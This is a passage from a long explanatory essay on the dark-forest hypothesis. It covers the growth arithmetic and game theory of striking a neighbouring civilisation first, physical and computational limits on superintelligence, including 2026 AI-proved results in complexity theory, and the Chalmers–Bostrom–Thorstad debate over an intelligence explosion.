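How fast would a young civilisation have to grow to overtake a much stronger one before word got out? None of these authors works it out, but a rough answer takes only simple arithmetic. Suppose the hunter is a million times more capable, by whatever measure, and has stopped growing. A millionfold increase is about twenty doublings, and the young civilisation has to fit them into the time light takes to travel to the hunter and back. If the distance is d light years, the growth rate it needs, compounded continuously, is:

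g = ln(1,000,000) / 2d ≈ 13.8 / 2d

| Distance in light years | Time available | Time per doubling | Growth needed each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.25 | 8.5 years | 5 months | About fivefold |
| 50 | 100 years | 5 years | 14% |
| 200 | 400 years | 20 years | 3.5% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 years | 100 years | 0.7% |

At 50 light years, the young civilisation would have to grow at a rate that no large economy has sustained for a century, but at 1,000 light years, growth that is slow by the standards of modern economies is enough. If humanity's power use rose by 1% a year, it would increase a millionfold in about 1,400 years, too soon for anyone more than 700 light years away to find out and respond in time.

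How soon a civilisation becomes capable also depends on what "capable" means. Kurzweil estimated that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every sixteen months, which would give a millionfold increase in about 27 years. To attack its neighbours, a civilisation also needs energy, materials and ships, and whichever of these takes longest to develop may determine when it can attack.

The weakest assumption in the calculation is that the hunter's capability does not grow. If it grows by 1% a year, the young civilisation must grow by 15% a year to catch up from 50 light years away, or by 1.7% a year from 1,000. If both grow at the same rate, the young civilisation never catches up. An intelligence explosion closes the gap only if the young civilisation has one and the hunter does not have another. In Naudé's version of the argument, the oldest civilisations had theirs long ago.

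A hunter might have stopped growing because it had reached technological maturity. Its neighbour could then match its technology but not surpass it, because both face the same physical limits. Even with equal technology, the two might differ hugely in size. If the hunter is a million times stronger because it occupies a million star systems, the newcomer can't catch up just by improving its technology at home. It has to occupy other stars, and it can't reach them faster than light.

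But a young civilisation can be dangerous before it overtakes the hunter, as long as it can do unacceptable damage. Korhonen draws on Cold War planning to suggest that a threat to destroy 1% to 10% of a civilisation may be enough to deter it. A hunter with a single planet could lose far more than that to a few fast probes, so it has reason to worry about much weaker neighbours. They pose little threat to a hunter with thousands of inhabited systems.

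Korhonen therefore expects the most threatening civilisations to be those that live in one star system but can send weapons to others. More powerful civilisations have little reason to exterminate anyone, because the victims could never have harmed them. This counts against the idea of godlike hunters, since the civilisations with the best reason to strike are still vulnerable. A possible reply is that a superintelligence stays small to remain hidden. It would then be vulnerable despite its intelligence, and might well fear a planet like ours.

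### Targets that outgrow the attack

A neighbour that develops quickly is also harder to kill. Korhonen warns that if attackers misjudge a planet's progress, their weapons may be centuries out of date on arrival. The defenders could work out what the weapons were for, survive them and hit back.

In *Dark Forest Theory*, the chance of an explosion and the chance that a strike succeeds are separate numbers, but this problem connects them. To see what difference that makes, suppose that a strike succeeds with probability s against a planet that has not had an explosion, and always fails against one that has. The overall chance of success, q, is then s(1 − γ). Since 1 − π equals (1 − p)(1 − γ), the condition for striking becomes:

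s(1 − γ) > (1 − p)(1 − γ)/2

The factor (1 − γ) cancels, leaving s > (1 − p)/2, so the chance of an explosion doesn't affect the threshold. If p is 0.05, the weapon has to work more than 47.5% of the time against an ordinary planet.

A technological explosion that makes a planet untouchable before the weapon lands is therefore no extra reason to fire. The argument for striking works only if the explosion makes the neighbour dangerous but leaves it easy to destroy. A superintelligence whose computers were all on one planet might fit that description for a while, but the longer the weapon takes to arrive, the less likely the neighbour is to still fit it.

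Even if its attack arrives in time, the attacker must identify the right targets, hit them hard enough, permanently destroy the victims' ability to retaliate, and avoid provoking anybody else. Korhonen calculates that an attacker 95% sure of each still faces a 19% chance that someone hits back. At 90%, the chance is 34%.

A few survivors could become a serious problem. Korhonen says 5,000 people growing in number by 1% a year could repopulate Earth with seven billion in little more than 700 years. The correct figure is about 1,400 years, but that is still very short for a civilisation that plans to survive for millions of years.

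### Third parties nobody has seen

Most versions of the argument consider only civilisations that already know about each other. Dam examined sixteen studies of whether to strike first, including several about human conflict, and ten of them assumed a known set of players. But no civilisation can be certain that it has found everyone nearby. Dam calls this an "open roster" and asks how likely an unseen party must be to get involved before the case for striking fails.

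The worked example is about as favourable to striking as it could be. A civilisation has found a neighbour that it knows will attack it repeatedly. There are three periods, and attacks can begin in the second. Without attacks, the civilisation has a 90% chance of surviving each period. Each attack by the neighbour is 99% likely to destroy it, and each of its own strikes is 90% likely to destroy the neighbour. If nobody else is involved, a civilisation that strikes is alive at the start of 2.63 of the three periods on average, compared with 1.91 for one that does nothing, a difference of 0.722.

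Now suppose there is an unseen third party that will destroy the neighbour anyway. It will protect the civilisation if the civilisation has held back, and attack it if it has struck. In this worst case, holding back comes out ahead by nearly 0.9 of a period. If w is the chance that an unseen party gets involved, striking is certain to remain the better choice only while:

(1 − w) × 0.722 ≥ w × 0.9

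That gives a threshold of w = 0.445. Below it, striking is better whatever else the civilisation believes about unseen parties. Above it, striking may still be better, but some possible belief about them makes it worse. Dam proves that if nothing limits what the unseen parties might do, the threshold is below one half for every choice, including doing nothing and offering to cooperate.

The threshold falls to 0.398 over seven periods and to 0.039 over about two hundred, because a helpful third party has longer to make a difference. If the nearest unseen party is so far away that its response takes five periods to arrive, the threshold over seven periods rises to 0.768. Light lag therefore protects an attacker from witnesses as well as hiding its victim's progress, but the attacker can never be sure how far away the nearest witness is.

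Dam's example concerns a known aggressor, but a young neighbour only might become one. Suppose it has a 52.5% chance of being an aggressor, as in the earlier example with an even chance of an explosion, and otherwise never attacks, even if the hunter strikes it. Striking is then better by only 0.38 of a period, and the threshold drops to 0.30. If the chance of its being an aggressor is 5%, the threshold is 0.04. The less likely the neighbour is to be dangerous, the less it takes for a possible third party to overturn the case for killing it.

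An unseen party could just as well punish restraint, so this is not a case for peace. Dam recommends no course of action. In one of Dam's examples, a civilisation's strike reveals its position to a weak raider, which quickly moves in. The weak raider will probably fail, but a much stronger raider is now slightly less likely to find its target still there. That is enough to send the stronger raider elsewhere, so the civilisation can expect to last longer than if it had done nothing. The example is contrived, but so is the helpful protector in the worst case above. Dam does establish that a case for striking first cannot rest only on facts about the neighbour.

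### Powerful telescopes

The economics writer Noah Smith objects in *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd* (2024) that keeping quiet would not protect Liu's civilisations, because there is little between the stars to block the view. A civilisation able to destroy planets could surely build large telescopes, or send probes, and look at every star. If the most powerful civilisations did this and killed whatever they found, we would not be here.

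The case for hiding is the stronger half of the dark-forest argument, but it works only if hiding makes a civilisation harder to find. If telescopes find quiet planets as easily as noisy ones, silence has drawbacks and no benefit.

Smith estimates that an array of telescopes would have to be as wide as Saturn's orbit to make out details one centimetre across from ten light years away, and doesn't expect anyone to build it. Large structures and machines that give off a lot of energy would be much easier to spot. A small, quiet civilisation might therefore escape notice for a long time, and no telescope can show a planet as it is today.

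A civilisation may also find its neighbours without knowing which ones are safe to attack, because power is hard to judge by observation. Korhonen imagines a sixteenth-century invader who approaches a modern seaside resort, sees the sails of the pleasure boats and concludes that his war galleon has nothing to fear. An advanced civilisation might look primitive for equally innocent reasons, or because it is setting a trap for attackers.

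Smith also asks who does the exterminating if everyone is hiding and nobody dares to build anything large. This is a good question because of the energy involved. Accelerating one tonne to half the speed of light takes at least as much energy as humanity uses in about two weeks, which a hidden civilisation might manage. Matching the impact that killed the dinosaurs would take as much as humanity uses in about three centuries. A civilisation that regularly sterilised planets would need a great deal of industry and would have to hide all of it.

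Korhonen points out that a hostile civilisation a billion years old could have stationed automatic weapons around most of the galaxy's stars long ago. It would have been foolish to wait until its victims had radio telescopes and rockets when it could have destroyed them as microbes. Earth has had life for billions of years, and nothing has destroyed it. Any hostile civilisation within reach of us has either failed to notice that life or seen no need to destroy it so far.

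## How far beyond human intelligence physics and computation allow

Physics and mathematics allow minds far more capable than ours, but they rule out some of the powers people usually attribute to gods and don't settle whether a few others are possible.

### Speed, numbers and quality

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes three forms that a superintelligence could take. A speed superintelligence can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster (Pablo, *Speed superintelligence*). A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing mind or organisation across many general fields (Leo and Pablo, *Collective superintelligence*). A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent" (Pablo and Leo, *Quality superintelligence*).

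Speed is the easiest to test for. Testers can give a machine and some people the same long jobs and compare how much time they take to produce work of equal quality. The jobs must be varied, because even a pocket calculator is far faster than any person at arithmetic. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, the outside world would seem very slow to a very fast mind, which might cope by being tiny or by living in a virtual world.

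The evidence for a collective superintelligence would be performance that kept rising as its members became more numerous or better organised, even though no single member improved. It should do best at work that divides into parts, such as engineering projects with thousands of components that can be designed at the same time. When a problem depends on a single idea, adding members would not produce that idea proportionally sooner.

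Quality is much harder to establish. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans can't do in practice, though in principle a person with pencil and paper could carry out any computation a machine can, one step at a time. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) puts the brain's activity at about 10¹⁶ calculations a second. At one step a second, a person would need more than 300 million years to work through one second of that activity by hand.

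To show quality, then, an observer would have to rule out speed and numbers as explanations. Good evidence would be a problem that had defeated many able people for decades and that a machine solved with less total thinking than they had already spent. The evidence would be stronger if people still couldn't understand the solution after years of study. Some of the AI proofs of autumn 2026 settled questions that experts had worked on for half a century, but people have since simplified some of these proofs. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass needed only eighteen pages to re-prove that a conjecture called the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. They used ChatGPT extensively but say the main ideas were their own.

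### Whether intelligence is one quantity

All three forms assume that one mind can be more intelligent than another, which is a problem if intelligence isn't a single quantity. A mind has many abilities, and one can improve without the others. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow quotes his 2022 article, written when machine learning seemed unable to learn even to add up a large collection of numbers. He admits that he failed to imagine AI finding proofs for itself within five years. AI's weakness at arithmetic in 2022 was a poor guide to how good it would become at mathematics.

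The strongest form of the objection is that "superintelligence" has no clear meaning. Without a single scale of intelligence, nobody can say that a machine is a thousand times more intelligent than a person. A machine that is superb at mathematics may be poor at predicting what strangers will do.

One mind can be superior to another even if intelligence has no single scale. If it does at least as well at every kind of intellectual work and better at some, it is the more capable, however we weight the kinds of work. The usual definition of superintelligence, which requires superiority in "nearly every field", works in much the same way. If each mind is better at some things, there may be no answer to which is more intelligent.

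This keeps the definition usable, but we can no longer describe a mind as "a thousand times as intelligent" as ours. It also doesn't show that a machine with one ability will have the others. People who do well at one kind of mental test tend to do well at others, but machines may not. A godlike intelligence needs to be good at astronomy, engineering and strategy, but not at poetry. It would be much less of a threat if it were very bad at strategy.

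### The energy needed to erase a bit

All computers give off heat, and the physicist Rolf Landauer found that some of this heat is unavoidable. Erasing one bit of information at temperature T releases at least this much energy:

E = k_B T ln 2

Here k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. At room temperature (300 kelvin) the minimum is 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* explains why erasing information can produce heat. Under the basic laws of physics, two different states never become one. When a computer resets a memory cell to 0, the information about whether the cell held 0 or 1 must therefore remain somewhere. If it isn't kept elsewhere in the computer, it passes into the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

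The human brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Dividing each by the energy per bit gives the most erasures that each could pay for at room temperature:

20 / (2.87 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ a second

3.8 × 10²⁶ / (2.87 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ a second

Brains and computer chips both use far more energy than the physical minimum. According to *Information thermodynamics* (2024), a synapse, a junction between nerve cells, needs about 5 million k_B T of energy to learn one bit, which is some 7 million times Landauer's minimum. Based on the figures in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, a switch in a modern computer uses about 3,500 times the minimum. Even at the brain's efficiency, the Sun's output could power about 2 × 10²⁵ human brains, or some two million billion for every person alive.

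Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information, although von Neumann had speculated that every logical operation must release this much heat. An operation that can be reversed, such as turning 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, has no minimum heat release, and Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer could perform any computation using only reversible operations. Such a machine could in principle do far more computation per joule, though a real one would still have to clear away its errors, which means erasing bits and so releasing heat.

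Waste heat could reveal a civilisation that is trying to hide. A computer that used the Sun's whole output would have to give off the same amount of power, or it would keep getting hotter. To do so at room temperature, it would need a surface as large as a sphere with a radius 1.7 times Earth's distance from the Sun. Astronomers elsewhere could see an enormous source of infrared light in place of an ordinary star. A superintelligence that wanted to stay hidden would have to use much less power.

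### Operations per kilogram

Landauer's limit concerns the energy a computer uses up. Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, also derives a limit from the energy a computer contains. In quantum mechanics, any change from one state to another clearly distinguishable state takes a minimum time, and the more energy a system has, the shorter that time is. A system with average energy E can therefore perform at most this many operations per second:

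2E / πħ

A computer with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. By Einstein's E = mc², a kilogram of matter contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, so a one-kilogram computer can perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, whatever its design. Dividing the energy among more parts lets more of them work at once but slows each one in proportion.

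Lloyd cautions that engineers may never reach this limit. A computer at the limit would have to put all its energy into computing, about as much as a 21-megatonne bomb releases. Nearly all the energy in an ordinary laptop is in the mass of its particles and isn't used for computing. But the limit is about 5 × 10³⁴ times the estimated 10¹⁶ calculations a second of a brain. A machine that fell short of the limit by a factor of a billion billion would still do about 5 × 10¹⁶ times as many calculations a second as a brain.

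### How large a fast mind can be

The speed of light limits the size of a mind more than its total power. The parts of a mind have to exchange signals, so it can't think as a single unit faster than signals can cross it. The fastest nerve signals travel at about 120 metres a second and take just over a thousandth of a second to cross a brain 15 centimetres wide. Light is 2.5 million times faster. If a mind is as closely connected as a brain and its signals travel at the speed of light, its width limits how fast it can think.

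| Width of the mind | Fastest thinking, compared with a human |
|---|---|
| 15 centimetres (a brain) | 2.5 million times faster |
| 375 metres | 1,000 times faster |
| 375 kilometres | The same |
| 12,700 kilometres (Earth) | 34 times slower |
| 515 million kilometres (the sphere around the Sun) | 1.4 million times slower |

A thought that takes a person one second would take the mind around the Sun about sixteen days. These figures are a rough guide, because a large mind could do most of its thinking locally and send few signals across. Such a mind would be a collective superintelligence, made of small, fast parts that communicate slowly with one another. A mind that spanned several stars would be more like a civilisation than a person, and its parts might disagree.

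Faster thinking also makes light lag seem longer. A mind that thinks a million times faster than we do would still wait eight and a half years for a reply from Proxima Centauri, which would seem as long to it as 8.5 million years would to us.

### Computation is not wisdom

These limits cap how much computing a mind can do but don't measure how well it thinks. The brains of a brilliant mathematician and a poor one both run on about 20 watts, so the energy limits are about the same for both. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) proposes measures of efficiency in bits per joule but does not offer them as a universal score for intelligence.

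The method matters too. A machine that searches an alphabetical list of a billion names from the top may need a billion steps to find one, while a person who keeps halving the list needs about thirty. Wisdom also includes knowing which questions are worth asking, which has no unit of measurement.

Physical limits rule out any mind that would need more computation than they allow, but they don't show that anyone could build a mind within those limits. Human brains show that 20 watts is enough for human intelligence. It would be surprising if evolution had found the best possible mind at that power, though this is a judgement of plausibility and does not follow from physics.

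### Chaos

Some limits remain however much hardware a civilisation has. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small differences grow exponentially. If an error starts at size δ and doubles every d days, the time it takes to reach size Δ is:

t = d × log₂(Δ/δ)

If the errors in a weather forecast doubled every two days, measuring the atmosphere a million times more accurately would extend the forecast by only about forty days, and another forty would require another millionfold improvement. The smallest disturbances in the real atmosphere grow faster than this, so the gain would be smaller. A faster computer would not improve the forecast once the measurements were the main source of error, and quantum mechanics rules out perfect measurements.

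Equations can also fail to match the physical world. In 2026, an OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can "blow up" to infinite values, which real fluids never do (*OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Scientific American). In such cases, a faster computer wouldn't correct the error, because the error comes from the equations.

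Control gets around some of these problems. A driver can't predict every gust of wind but can correct the steering. Similarly, a weapon that tracks its target and corrects its course doesn't need a perfect forecast, and planets' orbits are predictable for millions of years anyway. Predicting a civilisation's history is much harder for a hunter, because it can't steer events on a planet that it sees only by light that left it years ago.

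### Missing data

No amount of intelligence can extract information that the evidence doesn't contain. Even a superintelligence couldn't tell from light that left Earth in 1826 whether we later had a nuclear war.

The chain of suspicion is partly a problem of missing data. By Bayes's rule, evidence changes the odds that a stranger is hostile as follows:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if hostile / chance of the evidence if friendly)

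If both kinds would send the same greeting, the fraction equals 1 and the greeting doesn't change the odds, however intelligent the recipient is. A superintelligence can do better only by finding evidence that would differ between the two kinds, such as how the stranger treats its weaker neighbours.

If the stranger were a machine and sent a complete copy of its program, the recipient might still be unable to tell whether it would ever attack. In Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), Fortnow recalls that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop, and that Rice's theorem extends this limit to almost any question about what programs compute. So no general test can tell whether an arbitrary mind would ever attack. Both results assume unlimited memory, which real machines lack, but checking a large machine could still take impossibly long.

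A general test isn't always necessary. Fortnow notes that before machine learning, people understood most well-designed programs, so a civilisation that wanted others to trust it could build a mind simple enough to check. It would still have to convince them that the program it sent was the one it was running.

### Hard problems

Other problems are hard because they have so many possible answers. Thirty yes-or-no choices have about a billion combinations, and sixty have about a billion billion. The table gives the largest problem a machine could finish in 13.8 billion years, the age of the universe, if it tried the combinations one by one and each took one operation or erasure.

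| Machine | Steps per second | Yes-or-no choices |
|---|---|---|
| 20 watts at Landauer's limit | 7 × 10²¹ | 131 |
| The Sun's output at Landauer's limit | 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ | 215 |
| One kilogram at Lloyd's limit | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 227 |
| The Sun's whole mass at Lloyd's limit | 10⁸¹ | 327 |

Increasing the available power from a brain's to a star's adds only 84 choices. A quantum computer could roughly double the numbers in the last column. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd applies his limit to the whole universe, and the total number of operations is still finite.

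Clever methods can avoid trying every combination, and how far they can go depends on whether P equals NP. Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, describes this as the question of whether every problem whose solution is easy to check is also easy to solve. "Easy" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If P equals NP, some method could efficiently find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof isn't too long. The question has been open since 1971, but most researchers think P and NP differ, which would mean that some problems with easily checked solutions have no method that is efficient in the worst case.

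### A barrier that fell

Many supposed limits on computation rested on a stronger claim, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether n yes-or-no questions can be answered so that every condition on a list is met, where each condition requires at least one of three particular answers. Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that, according to the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c above zero.

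In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic disproved the exponential time hypothesis. The exponent in the running time of OpenAI's algorithm grows roughly as n log log n / √(log n), which is slower than any fixed fraction of n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another algorithm that is faster than the hypothesis allowed and also counts the solutions. Before that month, a careful list of things no superintelligence could do might have included solving 3-SAT this quickly. The hypothesis was only a conjecture, and other limits that rest on conjectures may be disproved in the same way.

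The practical effect, however, is close to nothing. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that even the faster version of OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than the about 2^266 atoms in the observable universe. Fortnow adds that the result gives nothing new for the travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, and he expects that no version of the algorithm will ever beat existing solvers. Those solvers handle many real cases of 3-SAT well, because they are often much easier than the worst cases.

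### Floors under computation

In November, AI also proved that some tasks can't be done with much less computation than they take now. The clearest example is multiplying two matrices, which are grids of numbers. This is one of the most common operations in computing and makes up most of the work of running a neural network. For square matrices with n rows and columns, the school method takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81, and decades of work brought the exponent down to about 2.37. Many researchers expected it to reach 2, the lowest conceivable value, because the answer alone has n² entries.

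The true exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, or 2.25. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes how OpenAI's AI first found a method that achieves this exponent and then, on 24 November, proved that no method can beat it. The proof is by contradiction. A faster method would let someone repeatedly shrink a network that tests whether all the words in a list are different, until the network was smaller than a separate proof shows is possible.

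The floor applies to grids of every size. With 10,000 rows and columns, the school method uses a trillion multiplications, and any method that works by arithmetic needs at least 500 million multiplications or divisions, so even a superintelligence using arithmetic couldn't cut the school method's count by a factor of more than 2,000. The proof covers arithmetic on whole numbers or other mathematical quantities but not circuits that work on individual bits, as Gasarch points out in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026). He thinks the same floor probably holds for those circuits too. A better-designed mind might get around the floor by multiplying fewer grids, or by multiplying them only approximately.

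For some tasks, humans had already found methods close to the fastest possible. The Fourier transform splits a signal into its frequencies, and a method used since the 1960s does this in about N log N steps for N data points. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reports OpenAI's proof that the minimum number of linear operations is about N√(log N). For a million data points, ignoring constant factors, the best possible method is only four or five times faster than the existing one.

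Another result comes closer to P versus NP. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that Anthropic and then OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. They showed that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent, a quantity defined for any square matrix, grows faster than any fixed power of the matrix's size. Aaronson had lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% when the Exponential Time Hypothesis fell, and this result raised it to 96%. A day later he wrote that he felt a proof was "not far". Earlier that month, before this result, Fortnow had written that P versus NP needs new techniques that AI won't find on its own.

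Whether P = NP may matter less to a superintelligence than one might expect. Fortnow asks what anyone could do with P = NP, apart from breaking codes, that other methods can't already do. Aaronson expects new algorithms to break some of the codes now in use whether or not P = NP. But even a proof that P = NP wouldn't expose every secret. If the sender scrambles a message with a random key as long as the message and uses the key only once, every message of that length is equally consistent with the scrambled text, so an eavesdropper lacks the data to tell which one was sent.

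### Which godlike powers are possible

| Power | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking a million times faster than a human | Allowed | Light can cross a brain-sized machine fast enough |
| Running trillions of human-level minds | Allowed | One star's output is far more than enough |
| Destroying a planet around another star | Allowed | A large industry could supply the energy |
| Seeing a distant planet as it is today | Forbidden | Light lag |
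| Thinking as one fast mind across a whole solar system | Forbidden | Signals take too long to cross |
| Foreseeing a civilisation's history in detail | Forbidden | Chaos and missing data |
| Telling a sincere greeting from an identical false one | Forbidden | The greeting contains no evidence either way |
| Efficiently solving every problem whose answers are easy to check | Undecided | P versus NP is open |
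| Having ideas that no human could ever understand | Undecided | No test has yet separated quality from speed and numbers |

Physics permits a godlike intelligence in the dark-forest sense, because it needs none of the powers that physics forbids. But even a superintelligence can't see its neighbours as they are today, foresee their future or read their intentions, so it has to guess which of them are dangerous. A hunter that could do these things would have no reason to strike the harmless ones.

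## The argument for an intelligence explosion, premise by premise

Physics permits minds far beyond ours, but a young civilisation would alarm its neighbours only if it could build them quickly. In the best-known argument that it could, Good reasoned that a machine better than any human at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

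In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) fills in some steps that Good skipped. He starts with humans designing a machine more intelligent than themselves. That machine can design something better than the best machine humans can design. Since humans designed it, it can design something better than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor.

But machines can keep getting more intelligent without ever passing a modest limit. Suppose the second machine is 10% more intelligent than the first, the third is 5% more intelligent than the second, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine is more intelligent than its designer, but none is more than about 21% more intelligent than the first. An explosion requires something that stops the gains from shrinking like this.

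### Three premises

Chalmers divides the argument into three premises:

1. There will be human-level AI before long.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. If there is AI of that kind, there will soon be superintelligence.

He defines superintelligence as a mind at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. This is stricter than the usual definition.

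Each premise holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their ability to create other intelligent beings, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop. Chalmers doesn't define a defeater as anything that would prevent a singularity, because then his conclusion would be true by definition.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon" means within decades. Many people who expect an intelligence explosion think it will be much faster, but the dark-forest argument doesn't depend on that. An explosion that took fifty years would still be sudden to a hunter 200 light years away.

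### Reaching human level and passing it

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, and we'll eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers who can plan ahead should be able to produce it much faster.

Some philosophers reply that a simulated brain might not be conscious or understand anything. Chalmers sets this aside by judging intelligence purely by behaviour. Behaviour is also the right test for the dark-forest argument, because a weapon does the same damage whether or not its designer was conscious.

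A weakness of the argument from evolution that matters more here is that intelligence might evolve extraordinarily rarely, as Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out. Anyone who wonders about it necessarily lives on a planet where it did evolve, so we can infer little from our existence about how hard that was. Chalmers (2012), in a second paper called *The Singularity*, accepts that this raises enough doubt that the case should rest mainly on the argument from brain simulation. If intelligence is that rare, the dark forest also contains very few civilizations.

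In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised if human-level AI arrived within three decades. This now looks too cautious. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, describe human-level AI as a concrete target for the next decade at many of the largest AI organisations. They also list what AI has already done, including translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks.

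The case for the second premise is that engineers will reach human-level intelligence by an "extendible" method, meaning one they can easily improve. Having children is not extendible because, as Chalmers observes, better sex does not produce cleverer babies. Simulating a brain is not extendible on its own, since a perfect copy is only as clever as the original. Machine learning is extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

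It would be a remarkable coincidence if this premise were false, because either humans would have to be at or near a peak of intelligence, or our ability to build minds would have to run out exactly at our own level.

### The proportionality thesis

The third premise relies on Chalmers's *proportionality thesis*, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine can build a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, it takes 49 generations to multiply intelligence by a hundred.

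The result depends heavily on how the gains change from one generation to the next. If each generation's gain is 10% divided by the generation's number (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), total growth has no ceiling. But a hundredfold increase then takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ generations, so growth without a ceiling can still be too slow to be useful.

Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for some type of machine that we can build, and only for perhaps a hundred generations. When the computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that ever smaller gains approach a limit, Chalmers replied that his definitions require each gain to be at least a certain size. That answers the logical point, but he still has to show that real machines would keep making gains of that size.

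His evidence is thin. He says that a 10% gain in intelligence would probably lead to all sorts of breakthroughs, and gives the example of Alan Turing. In his view, a relatively small difference in ability allowed Turing to design a computer when an average person would have designed nothing of importance.

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, makes two objections to this example. First, Turing worked at the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so his success is weak evidence of what happens after many rounds of improvement. Second, Chalmers treats intelligence and skill at design as interchangeable. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they did not design computers.

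Chalmers answers part of the second criticism by showing that the argument works without any single quantity called intelligence. It needs only one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and others we care about, such as science or warfare. Thorstad replies that Turing's machines had no obvious ability to design anything, so the example doesn't show self-amplification either. He is right, and his point about timing is just as damaging, because one early success can't show that the thesis holds for a hundred generations.

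Chalmers largely agrees. In 2012 he wrote that his argument might well depend on the proportionality thesis, and that he was disappointed none of the 26 commentaries on his paper had focused on it.

He also retells a parody that he heard from a teacher at a talk in Berkeley. In it, a superteacher is someone who surpasses every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects one, probably because pupils' brains can absorb only so much. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so the form alone can't make Good's argument convincing. Machine design would also have to differ from teaching in some way that lets the improvements continue.

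### Bostrom's formula

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom puts the question as a formula, which Thorstad quotes:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

*Optimisation power* is the amount of design effort going into the system, weighted by its quality. *Recalcitrance* is how much of that effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. Progress is fast when optimisation power is high and recalcitrance is low.

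In Bostrom's best-known example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months, and then becomes infinite. These figures follow if the machine starts at intelligence I = 1, contributes effort in proportion to I, and at first contributes exactly as much as its human developers, whose effort stays constant. With R for recalcitrance:

dI/dt = a(1 + I)/R, where a = ln 2 / 18 per month

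Bostrom assumes that R is 1/I, so improving the machine gets easier as it gets cleverer. The table shows what happens if only that assumption changes.

| Recalcitrance | First doubling | Thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as intelligence rises (R = 1/I) | 7.5 months | 18 months |
| Stays the same (R = 1) | 10.5 months | 13 years |
| Rises with intelligence (R = I) | 15 months | 2,100 years |

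The first doubling takes about a year in every row, so anyone who watched only that doubling would have trouble telling an explosion from two thousand years of slow progress.

Bostrom supports his assumption with Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. He supposes that machines' capacity has doubled every 18 months while the effort to improve them stayed roughly constant, which would mean recalcitrance was falling. Thorstad objects that a doubling in hardware is not a doubling in intelligence, and that the effort was far from constant. By one estimate he cites, the research needed to keep Moore's law going rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

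Bostrom also expects low recalcitrance because developers might quickly improve the first simulated brain, train a machine on a much larger library, or give it more hardware. Thorstad finds these gains plausible but sees no reason to think they would last. Bostrom also suggests that one clever software insight might be all that is missing, but Thorstad thinks this restates the hope without giving evidence for it.

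Thorstad's criticism removes the support for the first row of the table, but the second row is enough for the dark-forest argument, because a thousandfold gain in 13 years is over before light can make a round trip to any star more than about seven light years away. Only the third row would give most neighbours within a thousand light years time to react.

### The evidence from human evolution

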